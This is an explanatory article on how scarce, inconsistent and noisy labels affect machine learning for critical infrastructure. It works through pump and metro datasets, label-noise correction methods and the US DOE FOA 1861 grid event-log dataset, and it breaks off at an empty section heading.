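# Scarce labels and inconsistent data in machine learning for critical infrastructure

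## What operational data and labels are, and why labels are scarce

Critical infrastructure means the systems that supply a country with electricity, water, fuel, transport and other services it depends on. The organisations that run these systems use machine learning to detect failing equipment, intruders and theft, among other things. The most common form is supervised learning, in which a program processes past examples with recorded correct answers and adjusts itself until its own answers match. Each recorded answer, such as "line fault" or "normal", is called a label. The ground truth is what actually happened, which a label may state wrongly or leave out.

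Utilities and industrial plants have plenty of sensor readings but very few labels. Many of those labels come from paperwork that staff kept for some other purpose, and some of that paperwork is wrong.

### From the sensor to the historian

Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitors or controls physical equipment such as pumps, breakers and turbines. For example, a sensor at a remote pumping station measures a pump's outlet pressure and sends the reading to an on-site controller, a small industrial computer. The controller compares the reading with a target and changes the pump's speed or a valve's position if the two differ. NIST, the US standards institute, describes the next steps in its 2023 guide to OT security. A server in a distant control centre polls the controller (requests its latest values) at a fixed interval, such as every 5 or 60 seconds. The server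 is part of the SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) system, which operators use to monitor and control remote equipment. The control centre displays the pressure, raises an alarm if it leaves its permitted range, and stores the reading in the historian, the plant's database of time-stamped readings.

Operational data loses detail between the controller and the stored record. A controller may run its loop every few milliseconds, but a server that polls it once a minute can miss a 20-second pressure surge. Storage limits can remove more detail, which is why *A dataset for fault detection and diagnosis of an air handling unit* (Ahern, O'Sullivan and Bruton, 2023) provides readings from a ventilation unit at a working industrial site only at 15-minute intervals.

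The historian also stores readings without their causes. A low pressure at 02:14 looks the same whether it came from a worn impeller, a half-closed valve or an operator's test, so someone has to find the cause in another record. Operators keep event logs of disturbances, trips and outages for their own purposes. These logs give a time and a short description, but only for events that operators noticed and thought worth recording. An alarm records when a reading crossed a limit, but not why. A work order shows which part a crew replaced and on what day, though the part may have been failing for weeks. An inspection is good evidence of a machine's condition, but only for that machine on that day. In a staged test, engineers cause the fault themselves, so they know its type and when it started and ended.

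Zhong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Unsupervised Paradigm in Time Series Anomaly Detection*, point out that plants already produce trip logs, incident investigations and maintenance orders, which can be turned into labels at almost no extra cost. This is most true of breakdowns severe enough to stop the machine. For milder or less clear-cut faults, somebody still has to work out the cause. *HardwareDx* (2026), which describes a repair system for data-centre machines, gives the example of a technician who reseats several components at once. If the machine recovers, the record shows what the technician did but not which component was at fault.

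### Ways to train a model on one pump

*LSTM VS. Feed-Forward Autoencoders for Unsupervised Fault Detection in Hydraulic Pumps* (Sánchez, Reyes and colleagues, 2026) uses data from an industrial pump whose sensors recorded 52 quantities every minute, including pressures, flow rates, vibration and motor current. Maintenance staff had marked seven faults, lasting from 42 minutes to nearly 140 hours. *Towards the Best Solution for Complex System Reliability* (2024) describes what appears to be the same record, with 220,320 readings from April to August 2018.

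A supervised model of this pump would learn the boundary between healthy and faulty minutes from examples of both. It needs enough faults to learn that boundary, and the developers must hold back some of the seven faults for testing.

Semi-supervised learning combines a few labelled examples with many unlabelled ones. Suppose an engineer has time to check only two of the pump's five months of data. The model learns what a fault looks like from the labels for those two months, and learns which patterns of readings tend to occur together from the other three. It can then apply the label from one minute to other minutes with similar readings. This method assumes that similar readings have the same cause, which is not always true in a plant.

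Normal-only training uses no fault examples. The model learns how the pump behaves when healthy and flags departures from that behavior. Sánchez and colleagues did this with an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild the original from them. Theirs compressed 51 sensor channels into eight numbers, leaving out one sensor that had recorded nothing. After training on about 185,000 minutes of healthy data, it rebuilt healthy readings well and unfamiliar ones badly, so they used the size of the error as an alarm signal and set the threshold from the errors on healthy data.

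The simplest version caught 99.7% of the faulty minutes, and 93% of the minutes it flagged were truly faulty. That 93% would be lower in normal operation, because faulty minutes made up 42% of the test data and are much rarer in normal use. Sánchez and colleagues put the faulty share of the whole log at 1% to 3%, but the fault durations they list add up to about 14,500 of its 220,320 minutes, or 6.6%. The model also flagged about 5% of healthy minutes in the test. With the same error rates and a fault share of 6.6%, just under 60% of flagged minutes would be real faults.

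Sánchez and colleagues, like many researchers, call their method unsupervised, but someone had to mark the seven faults before they could be removed from the training data. Zhong and colleagues distinguish models that learn from an unsorted stream from models that learn only from stretches believed to be clean. Normal-only training belongs to the second group. If nobody notices a fault, it stays in the training set as an example of normal operation, and the model learns from this contaminated normal data to accept the fault it should flag.

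Other settings use partial knowledge. In weak supervision, engineers create labels by combining several easily obtained but unreliable sources. For the pump, these might be alarms, work orders and a rule about low flow. Positive-unlabelled learning would treat the seven confirmed faults as certain and every other minute as unknown rather than healthy. In active learning, engineers use the model to help choose which minutes to examine next.

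### Why labels are scarce

Serious failures are rare because engineers design and maintain infrastructure to avoid them. *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems* (2026) puts the typical share of faulty examples in many industrial problems at under 1%.

Maintenance then prevents many failures. When a crew hears a bearing grinding and replaces it, the bearing's record ends before the failure a model was supposed to learn from. *Neuro-symbolic AI for Predictive Maintenance (PdM)* (2026), a review, calls the lack of complete run-to-failure records "the single greatest threat" to predicting how long equipment will last. In *Machine and Component Residual Life Estimation through the Application of Neural Networks* (2007), eight identical slurry pumps in a processing plant failed 11 times over 791 days, and staff stopped a pump on a warning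 another eight times. So 8 of the 19 histories end with no failure, and nobody knows when those pumps would have broken down. The study describes 11 failures as surprisingly many and suggests that the plant may have applied its maintenance policy inconsistently, in which case consistent maintenance would have left even fewer examples of failure.

Protective equipment has a similar effect on a much shorter timescale. A relay that disconnects a faulty line, or an interlock that shuts a valve, leaves a precise log entry that is useful as a label. But it also ends the fault, so the sensors record only the beginning. Some developers choose a prediction target that suits the data they have. *Long-Horizon Transformer—Quantile Fault Prediction for Multi-Site Industrial Predictive Maintenance* (Poland, Ravi and Helian, 2026) uses data from production machines that crews repair before they fail. Its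 model is trained to predict whether a confirmed fault will occur within 7, 14 or 30 days, instead of how much life a machine has left.

Operators also cannot wreck a working pump to obtain examples of failure, so researchers use test rigs. *Comparative Study on Semi-supervised Learning Applied for Anomaly Detection* (2023) uses data from a hydraulic rig, where each of 2,205 one-minute samples has a known degree of internal pump leakage. *In-Situ Model Validation for Continuous Processes Using In-Network Computing* (2025) imitates a failing pump by partly closing a valve, to 20% for a "warning" and 40% for an "error". The tank fills more slowly, as it would with a failing pump, but the bearings and impeller are undamaged, so a model that relied on vibration would learn nothing about wear. *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems* notes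 that artificial data cannot fully replace real data while their distributions differ, and that the tests needed to gather labels may cost too much anyway. Staged attacks on small water-treatment plants, which supply much of the data for intrusion research, are also imperfect substitutes for real ones. By contrast, *Grounded Well-Condition Anomaly Detection on the Volve Field* (2026) describes an offshore oil field whose operating history is entirely real but contains no fault labels.

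Historian data is hard to label by hand because only a few people at a plant can recognise a sticking valve from a set of traces, and they have other work to do. For *Hybrid Modelling for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems*, Boerjan, Schivo and Maathuis interviewed 16 staff of a European railway infrastructure manager about what could go wrong in its train-control system, and built a detailed model of attacks and faults with each of ten experts. They still judged manual labelling impractical, given the size and complexity of such data, and used a clustering program to propose the labels. *HardwareDx* reports the same problem with data-centre machines. To label faults by component, experts have to infer root causes from repair histories, and the results are prone to noise and ambiguity. To avoid depending on that work, the system's developers trained it to predict the repair action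 instead, and used a set of expert-checked repair histories for evaluation.

A plant that has good labels also has reasons not to share them. Process readings can reveal how a site operates, and *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners abroad, lists them among the data that operators should protect. This obstacle is especially severe for researchers seeking power grid data. A company that does release records may first remove details from them. The machines that Poland and colleagues studied belong to one company with nine factories, and the factory names, locations, and descriptions of the equipment and products had been removed before the analysis. Removing these details protects the company, but an engineer elsewhere would want them when deciding whether the labels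 apply to another machine.

Data and labels from one machine often will not apply to another. Two pumps of the same model can differ in load, pipework, sensor position and control settings, all of which change what counts as a normal reading. *Cross-Asset Knowledge Transfer for Early Fault Detection of Data-Scarce Assets* (2026) addresses the usual situation with a new machine. The operator has some early healthy readings from one bearing, no faults, and a full history from a different bearing that may or may not be relevant. Poland and colleagues had favourable conditions for transfer, with 72 machines of one type. They tested on 15 machines not used to train the model, and at 30 days it reached an F1 score of about 80% (F1 combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of faults found). They make no claim about factories outside the nine in their study, or about other kinds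 of equipment.

Cyberattacks are the extreme case of scarce labels. Cook (2023), in *Anomaly diagnosis in industrial control systems for digital forensics*, lists eight of the best-known incidents, from the Stuxnet malware of 2010 to ransomware in the oil and gas sectors in 2020 and 2021. They cover power, water, petrochemicals, steel and aluminium, and not all of them disturbed a physical process. An attack in Ukraine in December 2015 did, cutting power to 225,000 people for up to six hours. Cook notes that attacks have become more common, but almost all plants have still never had a confirmed attack with a physical effect. Some attacks may also have been recorded as equipment faults, because the two can change the physical process in the same way. Cook points out that the logs and alarms in controllers are meant to help engineers trace faults, and contain little of the detail an investigator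 would need to tell a fault from an attack.

### Rows, events and kinds of event

Published datasets can make the shortage look smaller than it is. Suppose a pump runs with a fault for ten hours and a sensor records its state every second:

10 hours × 3,600 seconds per hour = 36,000 labelled rows.

A ten-hour fault recorded once per second produces 36,000 rows, all describing one event. The rows share a cause, a machine, a season and a maintenance crew, and each row adds almost nothing to the one before it. The same fault would still be one event if the plant had stored a value every minute, which would give 600 rows, or every 15 minutes, which would give 40.

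*The MetroPT dataset for predictive maintenance* (Veloso, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) presents a record from the compressed-air unit of a metro train in Porto, in which the two counts differ widely. The table compares this record with the pump and with one training set that Zhong and colleagues took from PSM, a public collection of server-monitoring data.

| Record | Rows | Rows inside a fault | Events |
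|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial pump, one row a minute | about 220,000 | about 14,500 | 7 |
| Porto metro train, one row a second | 10,979,547 | about 255,000 | 3 |
| PSM, smallest training set | 8,784 | not given | 12 |

The metro record has more than a thousand times as many rows as the PSM training set but a quarter as many events. Its three events are two air leaks and one oil leak.

Labels can be scarce in three ways that people often confuse, and each needs a different remedy. If too few time steps are labelled, an engineer can label more of the existing record. If the record contains too few independent events, labelling more of the same faults does not help, and the operator must wait for new events or pool data from other machines. Even after both remedies, the data may still cover too few kinds of event, because a hundred bearing failures contain no information about what a cracked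 housing looks like.

Long faults also distort scores. Of the pump's 14,500 faulty minutes, 58% belong to the longest fault. A detector that missed the 42-minute fault but caught every other faulty minute would score 99.7%, the same score as the simplest model of Sánchez and colleagues. That model may well have caught all seven faults, but it is impossible to tell from the score alone.

Zhong and colleagues tested how many events are enough by training a small supervised model on between 1 and 15 events from PSM and from SWaT, a water-treatment plant built for research. With three events or fewer, the model did badly. On a measure of how clearly a model separates faults from normal operation, it overtook complex models trained without labels somewhere between five and seven events. In a second experiment on PSM, scored by an average of six measures, the supervised model reached 39.9 with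 12 training events, against 44.2 for principal component analysis, a simple statistical method that needs no labels. It moved ahead with 23 events, at 46.7 against 44.5, and stayed ahead with 35. The training period grew along with the number of events, so the gain does not come from labels alone. Five to seven events is probably best read as a lower limit under good conditions.

More examples of familiar events did not help the supervised model detect an unfamiliar one. In the SWaT data, it gave no alarm when one channel dropped sharply. Zhong and colleagues attribute this to the training labels, which included no similar drop. The models trained without labels also missed it.

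### Four kinds of error in the record

Even a record with labels can be wrong in several ways. These are easy to confuse because each produces a row whose label does not match its reading.

A label is missing when a fault happened and nobody recorded it. *MEDEP*, a study of how to find maintenance events in sensor data, treats one public dataset as exceptional because its maintenance log is complete, and notes that logs in other applications may not be. According to Zhong and colleagues, archives also hold too many severe and easily recognised failures and too few slow or subtle ones. This is selection bias, a systematic difference between the examples that get labels and those the model is later used on.

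A wrong label gives an event the wrong name. In the metro data, Veloso and colleagues describe the failure of 28 February 2022 as a burst pipe that fed the brakes and suspension, and the failure of 23 March as a fault in the air dryer. *An explainable machine learning framework for railway predictive maintenance*, which reuses the data, swaps the two. The swap doesn't affect a model that only separates failure from normal running, but a model meant to tell the crew which component to open would learn to name the wrong one.

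A reading can be wrong even when its label is correct. When the Porto train enters a tunnel and loses its satellite signal, the recording system writes zero for the position, which places the train in the Atlantic off West Africa. Because the zeros fill these gaps, Veloso and colleagues can report that the data have no missing values. Repairing gaps afterwards can also introduce false readings. Sánchez and colleagues filled gaps in the pump's record by drawing a straight line between the values on either side, which is reasonable for a short gap but would hide anything unusual that happened during it.

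A wrong time attaches a correct label to the wrong rows. If a crew logs the start of the ten-hour fault one hour late, 3,600 faulty rows are labelled "normal". This may have happened in Porto on 23 March. The maintenance report puts the air-dryer failure between 14:54 and 15:24, which covers 1,800 rows. In describing the same failure, Veloso and colleagues report drops in air pressure between 12:00 and 14:00 that were large enough to set off the driver's warning. If those drops belong to the failure, the label starts almost three hours late and leaves out far more of the event than it includes. The start and end times in the report for the oil leak span 238,680 seconds, but the published row count for that period is 281,800. At one row a second, both figures cannot be right, and the dataset's description doesn't show which one to correct.

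## What wrong labels do to a classifier, and how far they can be corrected

How much wrong labels harm a model depends less on how many there are than on which labels are wrong. Suppose a model must classify windows (short stretches of sensor readings, such as one minute of a pump's data) as "fault" or "normal". If the errors are random, the model can learn almost what it would have learned from correct labels, though it needs more data. If the errors depend on the readings, more data of the same kind may not help at all.

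### Uniform, class-dependent and instance-dependent noise

Under uniform noise, every label has the same chance of being wrong. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, explains that this is the mildest case because, on average, it leaves the ranking of candidate models unchanged. For example, if 10% of labels are flipped at random, a model that is wrong on 2% of windows will disagree with 11.6% of the labels, and a model that is wrong on 5% will disagree with 14%. The better model still ranks first, but its lead shrinks from 3 percentage points to 2.4, so developers need more examples to detect it.

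Under class-dependent noise, faults and normal windows are mislabelled at different rates. Let r₊ be the share of true faults labelled "normal", and r₋ the share of normal windows labelled "fault". Operators miss faults far more often than they report ones that didn't happen, so r₊ is usually much larger than r₋. When r₋ is zero, every fault label is correct but some faults lack one, which is the positive-unlabelled setting.

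Under instance-dependent noise, the chance of an error also depends on the readings themselves. An operator who always logs a burst pipe but often overlooks a slow leak produces noise of this kind. *Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning under a Structural Causal Model* (2021) describes it with a separate table of error rates for each example, whereas class-dependent noise needs only one table for the whole dataset.

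### How the noise shifts a model's probabilities

Let p be the true probability that a window with certain readings is a fault. A window can get a fault label in two ways. It may be a fault that the operator labelled correctly, which has probability (1 − r₊) × p, or a normal window that the operator labelled wrongly, which has probability r₋ × (1 − p). Adding these gives the probability of a fault label:

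observed probability = (1 − r₊ − r₋) × p + r₋

A model trained on the noisy labels learns this observed probability instead of p. Suppose r₊ = 0.3 and r₋ = 0.002, and the developer wants an alarm whenever a fault is more likely than not. The observed probability reaches 50% only when

p = (0.5 − r₋) / (1 − r₊ − r₋) = 0.498 / 0.698 ≈ 71%.

The model therefore raises no alarm for windows whose true probability of a fault is between 50% and 71%. Uniform noise doesn't shift the 50% threshold, because r₊ and r₋ are equal. Operators who worry about missed faults set lower thresholds, but these shift too. An alarm set at an observed probability of 10% goes off when the true probability reaches 14%, while any threshold below 0.2% flags every window, because the observed probability never falls below r₋.

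The formula is a rising straight line as long as r₊ + r₋ is less than 1, so windows keep their order. *Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification* (2021), which applies the idea to telescope data, points out that a model can learn the best possible scoring from noisy labels and only the threshold is hard to find. A utility that sends a crew to the 20 highest-scoring pumps each week needs only the order. *Unbiased Loss Functions for Multilabel Classification with Missing Labels* (2021) notes that the AUC, a common measure of how well a model ranks examples, is robust to such noise for the same reason.

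### When faults are rare

If 100 of 100,000 windows are faults and the error rates stay the same, operators label 70 of the faults correctly and overlook 30. They also label 0.2% of the 99,900 normal windows, or about 200, as faults. That makes about 270 fault labels, of which only 26% are correct.

Yet 99.8% of all labels are right, so a check of overall label accuracy would find almost nothing wrong. The trouble comes from r₋, because even a tiny share of the normal windows can outnumber the faults. If r₋ were 0.0001, there would be 10 false fault labels instead of 200, and 88% of the fault labels would be right. *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (Yao, Rava and colleagues, 2021) cites an estimate that about 5% of labels in real-world databases are wrong. At that rate in both classes, this record would have 95 correct fault labels and 4,995 false ones.

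### Correcting the loss

During training, a model receives a penalty, called the loss, for each answer that disagrees with the label. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels* (2013), change the loss so that the errors cancel out on average. Write F for the penalty the model would receive if the window were a fault, and N for the penalty if it were normal. The corrected losses are:

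- for a window labelled "fault": [(1 − r₋) × F − r₊ × N] / (1 − r₊ − r₋)
- for a window labelled "normal": [(1 − r₊) × N − r₋ × F] / (1 − r₊ − r₋)

Suppose the model assigns a 90% probability of a fault to a window that does contain one. With the usual logarithmic loss, F is 0.105 and N is 2.303. The operator labels such a window "fault" 70% of the time, which gives a corrected loss of −0.839, and overlooks the fault 30% of the time, which gives a corrected loss of 2.309. The average is 0.105, the same loss a correct label would have given.

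The correction is right only on average, and a single window can get a very misleading penalty, even a negative one. Dividing by 1 − r₊ − r₋ makes these errors larger as the noise grows. They would cancel out over thousands of independent faults, but may not over 100.

Natarajan and colleagues also give a simpler method, which keeps the ordinary loss but reweights each mistake. At the error rates above, disagreeing with a fault label should have a weight of 0.649 and disagreeing with a normal label a weight of 0.351. These weights give the classifier with the fewest errors overall. When only one window in a thousand is a fault, though, a model can make very few errors by hardly ever raising an alarm.

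They simulated the noise in their tests. On one artificial dataset, the weighting method was still 88.5% accurate with 40% of labels flipped, compared with 90.8% with none flipped. The corrected loss did less well on a set of heart-disease records, where accuracy fell from 83% with 20% of labels flipped to 57% with 40% flipped, barely better than always giving the more common answer. Wrong guesses about the noise rates did little harm in most tests. But the rarer class made up at least 29% of examples in the six real datasets they used, and wrong guesses matter much more when faults are rare. In the example above, a developer who believed that r₋ was 0.001 when it was 0.002 would calculate that the record contained about 243 faults instead of 100.

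### Measuring the noise rates

*Peer Loss Functions* (2019) describes having to know the error rates as the bottleneck in applying such corrections, and proposes a loss that doesn't need them. Alternatively, developers can estimate the rates by asking an engineer to check a small set of windows and counting the errors. This trusted set must be a random sample of the windows it represents, and the engineer's answers must be right.

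In the rare-fault example, r₋ is easy to measure. The engineer checks the 270 windows labelled as faults, finds that about 200 are normal, and divides that count by the total number of normal windows.

Measuring r₊ is much harder, because the 30 overlooked faults are among 99,730 windows labelled "normal", about one in 3,300. If the engineer checks 1,000 of these windows at random, there is a 74% chance of finding no faults and estimating r₊ as zero. If the engineer finds one, the estimate would be about 100 overlooked faults and an r₊ of 59%, when the true value is 30%. A useful estimate would take tens of thousands of checks, or a separate source that records faults whether or not an operator noticed them.

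### Confident learning and co-teaching

Other methods try to find the wrong labels. *Confident Learning* (2019), by Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, trains a model on part of the data to predict the rest, and repeats this until every window has a prediction from a model that was not trained on it. It then calculates a threshold for each class. The fault threshold is the average predicted probability of "fault" among windows labelled "fault", and the normal threshold is calculated the same way. A window counts as a likely fault if its fault probability is above the fault threshold, and likewise for normal. If it passes both thresholds, it is assigned to the class with the higher probability. The developer then removes the windows whose estimated class conflicts with their original label and trains again.

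With an ideal model, this method finds all 200 false labels and all 30 overlooked faults in the rare-fault example. The model gives every true fault an observed probability of 0.7 and every normal window 0.002. The average among windows labelled "fault" is 0.18, so all 100 true faults pass the fault threshold and no normal window does. The method depends on the order of the probabilities rather than their exact values, but the faults must still stand out from normal operation. If the 30 overlooked faults look almost normal, the model gives them low fault probabilities and the method misses their wrong labels.

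Han and colleagues introduced co-teaching in 2018 for deep neural networks, which tend to learn common patterns before they memorise individual label errors. Two networks train together. For each small batch of data, each network selects the examples on which its own loss is lowest and passes them to the other to learn from. Because the two start from different random settings, they make somewhat different mistakes, so each can filter out errors that the other would have kept. Developers must choose what share of examples to drop, usually from an estimate of the noise rate.

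Co-teaching also assumes that a high loss is a sign of a wrong label. When faults are rare, a network first learns to predict "normal" for almost every window, so every window labelled "fault" has a high loss, whether its label is right or wrong. In the rare-fault example, about 230 labels are wrong. A developer who dropped the 230 windows with the highest loss could lose most of the 70 correct fault labels along with the wrong ones.

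### Why errors in operating records are different

Natarajan and colleagues assume that labelling errors are independent of each other, but in operating records one late log entry can mislabel an hour of readings, as in the earlier example of 3,600 faulty rows labelled "normal". If the 200 false fault labels are scattered at random among normal windows, they share no pattern for the model to learn. But if they all come from one 200-minute maintenance test that someone logged as a fault, they share a distinctive pattern, and the model learns to raise an alarm at every maintenance test.

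Label errors that come in blocks also interfere with confident learning. If the developer splits the windows at random, some minutes of the maintenance test go into the training data and others are held out. The model learns the wrong label from the training minutes and predicts it for the held-out minutes, so the error goes undetected. Keeping each event whole when splitting the data avoids this, but with only a handful of events, there may be too few left to train on.

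The errors also depend on the signal, because operators are most likely to overlook weak events. Suppose 60 of the 100 faults are strong and operators miss 10% of them, while 40 are weak and operators miss 60%. They miss 6 + 24 = 30 faults in total, so the average r₊ is still 0.3. But a window that is certainly a strong fault has a 90% chance of being labelled a fault, and one that is certainly a weak fault has a 40% chance. Correcting both with the average rate gives 57% for the weak fault and an impossible 129% for the strong one.

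The order of the windows changes too. A window with an even chance of being a strong fault or normal has an observed probability of 45%, so it ranks above the window that is certainly a weak fault, at 40%. The crew that visits only the 20 highest-scoring pumps would get the wrong list, and moving the threshold would not correct the order.

*Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) extends the corrected loss to this kind of noise. In principle, developers could use a separate error rate for each window, but they would first have to know those rates.

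### Why the noisy data cannot settle the error rates

Liu, Cheng and Zhang (2022), in *Identifiability of Label Noise Transition Matrix*, show with a small example why these rates are so hard to find. Put in terms of faults, suppose that windows with certain readings have a fault label 70% of the time. There are at least two possible explanations:

- All of these windows are faults, and operators overlook 30% of them.
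- Only 70% are faults. Operators overlook 10% of those, and put a fault label on 23.3% of the normal windows. This gives 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.233 × 0.3 = 0.70.

Both explanations predict the same labels, so a larger record would only make the 70% figure more precise. Statisticians call the error rates "not identifiable" because different values fit the data equally well.

Liu and colleagues prove that three independent labels for the same example, with the same error rates, are necessary and sufficient to identify those rates, provided that each label carries some information about the truth. With two classes, three labels are needed because there are three unknowns: the true probability of a fault, r₊ and r₋. One label provides one frequency, the share of fault labels. Two labels provide two, because each window can have zero, one or two fault votes and the three shares must add up to 100%, and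 three labels provide three. *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning* (2023) drops the condition that each label be informative and reaches a less optimistic result about how many labels are needed.

A plant's alarm, operator's log and work order can each supply a label, but the labels aren't independent when the operator writes the log entry because of the alarm, as often happens, and the planner raises the work order because of the log entry. If the alarm doesn't sound, the other two may be missing as well. Co-teaching has a similar weakness. Liu and colleagues count the original label and the other network's judgement as two noisy labels, one short of the three needed, and warn that more networks would probably produce labels that depend on each other.

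Methods that use a single label per example need an extra assumption. Some rely on anchor points, which are examples whose true class is certain. If engineers stage 50 leaks and operators log 35, r₊ for such leaks is about 30%, though leaks that develop slowly may be harder to notice. Other methods also use the labels of the two most similar examples, assuming that all three have the same true class. Liu and colleagues report that this held for more than 99% of examples when the measure of similarity came from clean labels, but for around 80% when it came from noisy ones. In plant data, the most similar windows are often the minutes just before and after, which got their labels from the same log entry, so an error in that entry affects all three labels.

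Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Instance-Dependent Label-Noise Learning with Manifold-Regularized Transition Matrix Estimation*, assume instead that similar examples have similar rates of labeling error. They cite evidence that people tend to give similar-looking things the same label. Their method did better than earlier ones on four datasets with artificial noise and two with real noise. The assumption is plausible when an operator judges traces by eye, but less so when errors in a log depend on who was on shift, because identical readings could then have very different error rates.

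### Controlling the miss rate

Operators usually care more about missed faults than about overall accuracy. Neyman-Pearson classification lets them limit the share of faults missed, for example to 5%, and then search for the classifier with the fewest false alarms within that limit.

With correct labels, the developer trains a model, applies it to faults held back from training, and sets the alarm threshold low enough to catch nearly all of them. Yao and colleagues calculate that the developer needs at least 59 held-back examples to be 95% confident of missing no more than 5% of faults. With exactly 59, the developer must set the threshold at the lowest of their scores. If that threshold missed more than 5% of faults, the chance of all 59 reaching it would be below 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. The examples must be independent, so 59 windows from one long fault would not be enough. The industrial pump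 described earlier had only seven faults in all, too few for this method.

Wrong labels make this method too cautious. In the rare-fault example, 74% of the held-back windows labelled as faults would really be normal. To flag 95% of the windows labelled as faults, a detector would have to flag at least 93% of normal windows, even if it recognised every true fault.

Yao and colleagues correct the threshold by estimating the gap between the apparent miss rate and the true one. If a is the share of fault labels that are right, and b the share of windows labelled "normal" that are really faults, then:

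apparent miss rate − true miss rate = (1 − a) / (a − b) × (share of fault-labelled windows flagged − share of normal-labelled windows flagged)

The method requires experts to supply values that do not overstate the noise. Estimates that are right on average will still sometimes overstate it, and the threshold then lets through too many faults. The correction also needs many fault labels. In the rare-fault example, the multiplier (1 − a) / (a − b) is about 2.9. The method divides the 270 windows labelled "fault" into three groups of 90 and uses one group to estimate the correction. Even for a perfect detector, the typical sampling error in that estimate would be about 13 percentage points, far too much for a 5% limit.

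Zhang, Tian and Li (2026), in *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood*, remove the need to know the noise rates by assuming that the true fault probability follows a particular curve. In the simplest case, this is the S-shaped curve of logistic regression, which rises from near 0 to near 1 as the readings become more extreme. Class-dependent noise makes the curve level off at r₋ at the bottom and 1 − r₊ at the top, so the noise rates can be read from these two levels. In practice, a program starts with a guess at the curve and the noise rates, calculates how likely each window is to be a true fault, updates the guess, and repeats until the fit stops improving. It then sets the threshold from the estimated probabilities.

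They compared the methods on simulated data with 5,000 examples labelled as each class, 10% of them wrongly, and set the miss-rate limit at 5%. Here, the class whose errors they limit stands for faults.

| Method | Faults missed | Normal examples flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring the noise | 0.6% | 62.2% |
| Yao and colleagues, with bounds on the noise | 0.5% | 63.0% |
| Yao and colleagues, with exact noise rates | 3.8% | 32.6% |
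| Zhang and colleagues | 5.0% | 27.9% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the earlier method can be as cautious as one that ignores the noise when only bounds on the noise rates are available. But their formula for the bounds always gives zero noise, so the second row probably shows the earlier method without its correction. The comparison that gives the earlier method the exact noise rates is fairer, and the new method raised fewer false alarms there without using those rates.

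The new method offers a weaker guarantee, however. Yao and colleagues limit the chance that a classifier exceeds the miss-rate limit, while the new method guarantees only that the miss rate approaches the limit as the data grow. In one test on simulated data that did not fit the assumed curve, it missed 6.1% of faults. Zhang and colleagues note that their estimates can be combined with the earlier way of setting thresholds to restore the stronger guarantee. They also tested the method on satellite images of farmland with artificially flipped labels. Its error rate was about 10% for one type of land, where the limit was 20%, and 8% to 10% for another, where the limit was 10%.

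Both methods assume that the noise depends only on the class, and Zhang and colleagues leave instance-dependent noise to future work. That assumption is the most serious limitation for a plant. If operators log none of the 40 weak faults, the fault labels cover only strong faults. A detector could then stay within the 5% limit by missing 5% of the strong faults, yet also miss every weak one, for a total of 43% of all faults.

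## The US transmission grid: operators' event logs used as labels

In 2018 the US Department of Energy announced a research programme, known by its funding number FOA 1861, to use the event logs of companies that run high-voltage power lines as labels for machine learning. Eight teams led by companies and universities received the same data, consisting of more than 20 terabytes of grid measurements and several thousand log entries. Most of the teams had to repair the labels before their models worked well.

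The measurements came from phasor measurement units (PMUs), grid sensors that report voltage, current and frequency 30 or 60 times a second with a satellite-based time stamp. A short circuit on a power line may last less than a second. SCADA may record only that a breaker opened, while a nearby PMU records how the voltage fell and recovered.

### Building the dataset

Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, assembled the data. *FOA 1861 Data Curation Overview* (Banning, Follum and Andersen, 2021) describes how hard it was to find utilities that could take part. Many kept PMU data only as long as regulators required. Some in the west were willing to share theirs, but the organisation that held their archives was closing and had no resources to retrieve them. The nine utilities that eventually contributed were those that had a surviving archive and were willing to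 share it, so they may not be typical.

The data cover three interconnections, which are regions in which all the generators are synchronized. The table combines the laboratory's figures with counts from *Learning-Based Real-Time Event Identification Using Rich Real PMU Data* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2020), a paper by one of the eight teams.

| Interconnection | Utilities | PMUs supplied | PMUs in final dataset | Logged events | Precision of logged times |
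|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern | 5 | 250 | 188 | 1,884 | minute |
| Western | 3 | 43 | 43 | 4,854 | minute |
| Texas | 1 | 221 | 215 | 29 | day |

No two utilities used the same file format. The laboratory converted kilovolts to volts, replaced each archive's code for a bad reading with an empty field, and left out PMUs with too few usable readings. It also kept the current from only one power line per PMU, although about half of the PMUs measured several. If a fault struck one of the other lines, the dataset doesn't include that line's current.

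One cleaning step probably hid bad data. Many PMUs send a status code with each reading, and zero means the PMU has detected no problem. About 40% of the data arrived without these codes, and the laboratory filled the gaps with zeros. Several teams used the codes to remove bad readings, but that filter would have kept every reading whose code had been missing.

The laboratory planned to divide the two years of data into 13 blocks of eight weeks. The first six weeks of each block were for training and the last two for testing, so both sets covered all four seasons.

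### What anonymisation removed

The utilities agreed to share their data on condition that the research teams could not easily tell where it came from. The laboratory gave each PMU a random number, removed locations from the event logs and withheld all maps of the network, so the teams did not know where any PMU was or which lines were connected.

This matters most for short circuits, which lower the voltage mainly in the surrounding area. *Big Data Synchrophasor Monitoring and Analytics for Resiliency Tracking (BDSMART)* (Kezunovic, Djokic and colleagues, 2022) puts the Eastern Interconnection at about 70,000 buses, the points where lines and equipment connect. With 188 PMUs, there is about one for every 370 buses. Many logged faults may have left no visible trace in any PMU record.

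Hart, Yan and colleagues (2021) point out in *PMU-Based Data Analytics Using Digital Twin and Phasor Analytics Software* that the missing locations also make other errors harder to correct. Suppose the log lists one line fault at 14:07, and two PMUs record voltage dips 30 seconds apart. An engineer may have no way to tell which dip belongs to the logged fault without knowing where the line is. Hart and colleagues, who worked at General Electric, suggested that data providers could name the PMU closest to each event, or divide each interconnection into a few regions.

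### Errors in the event logs

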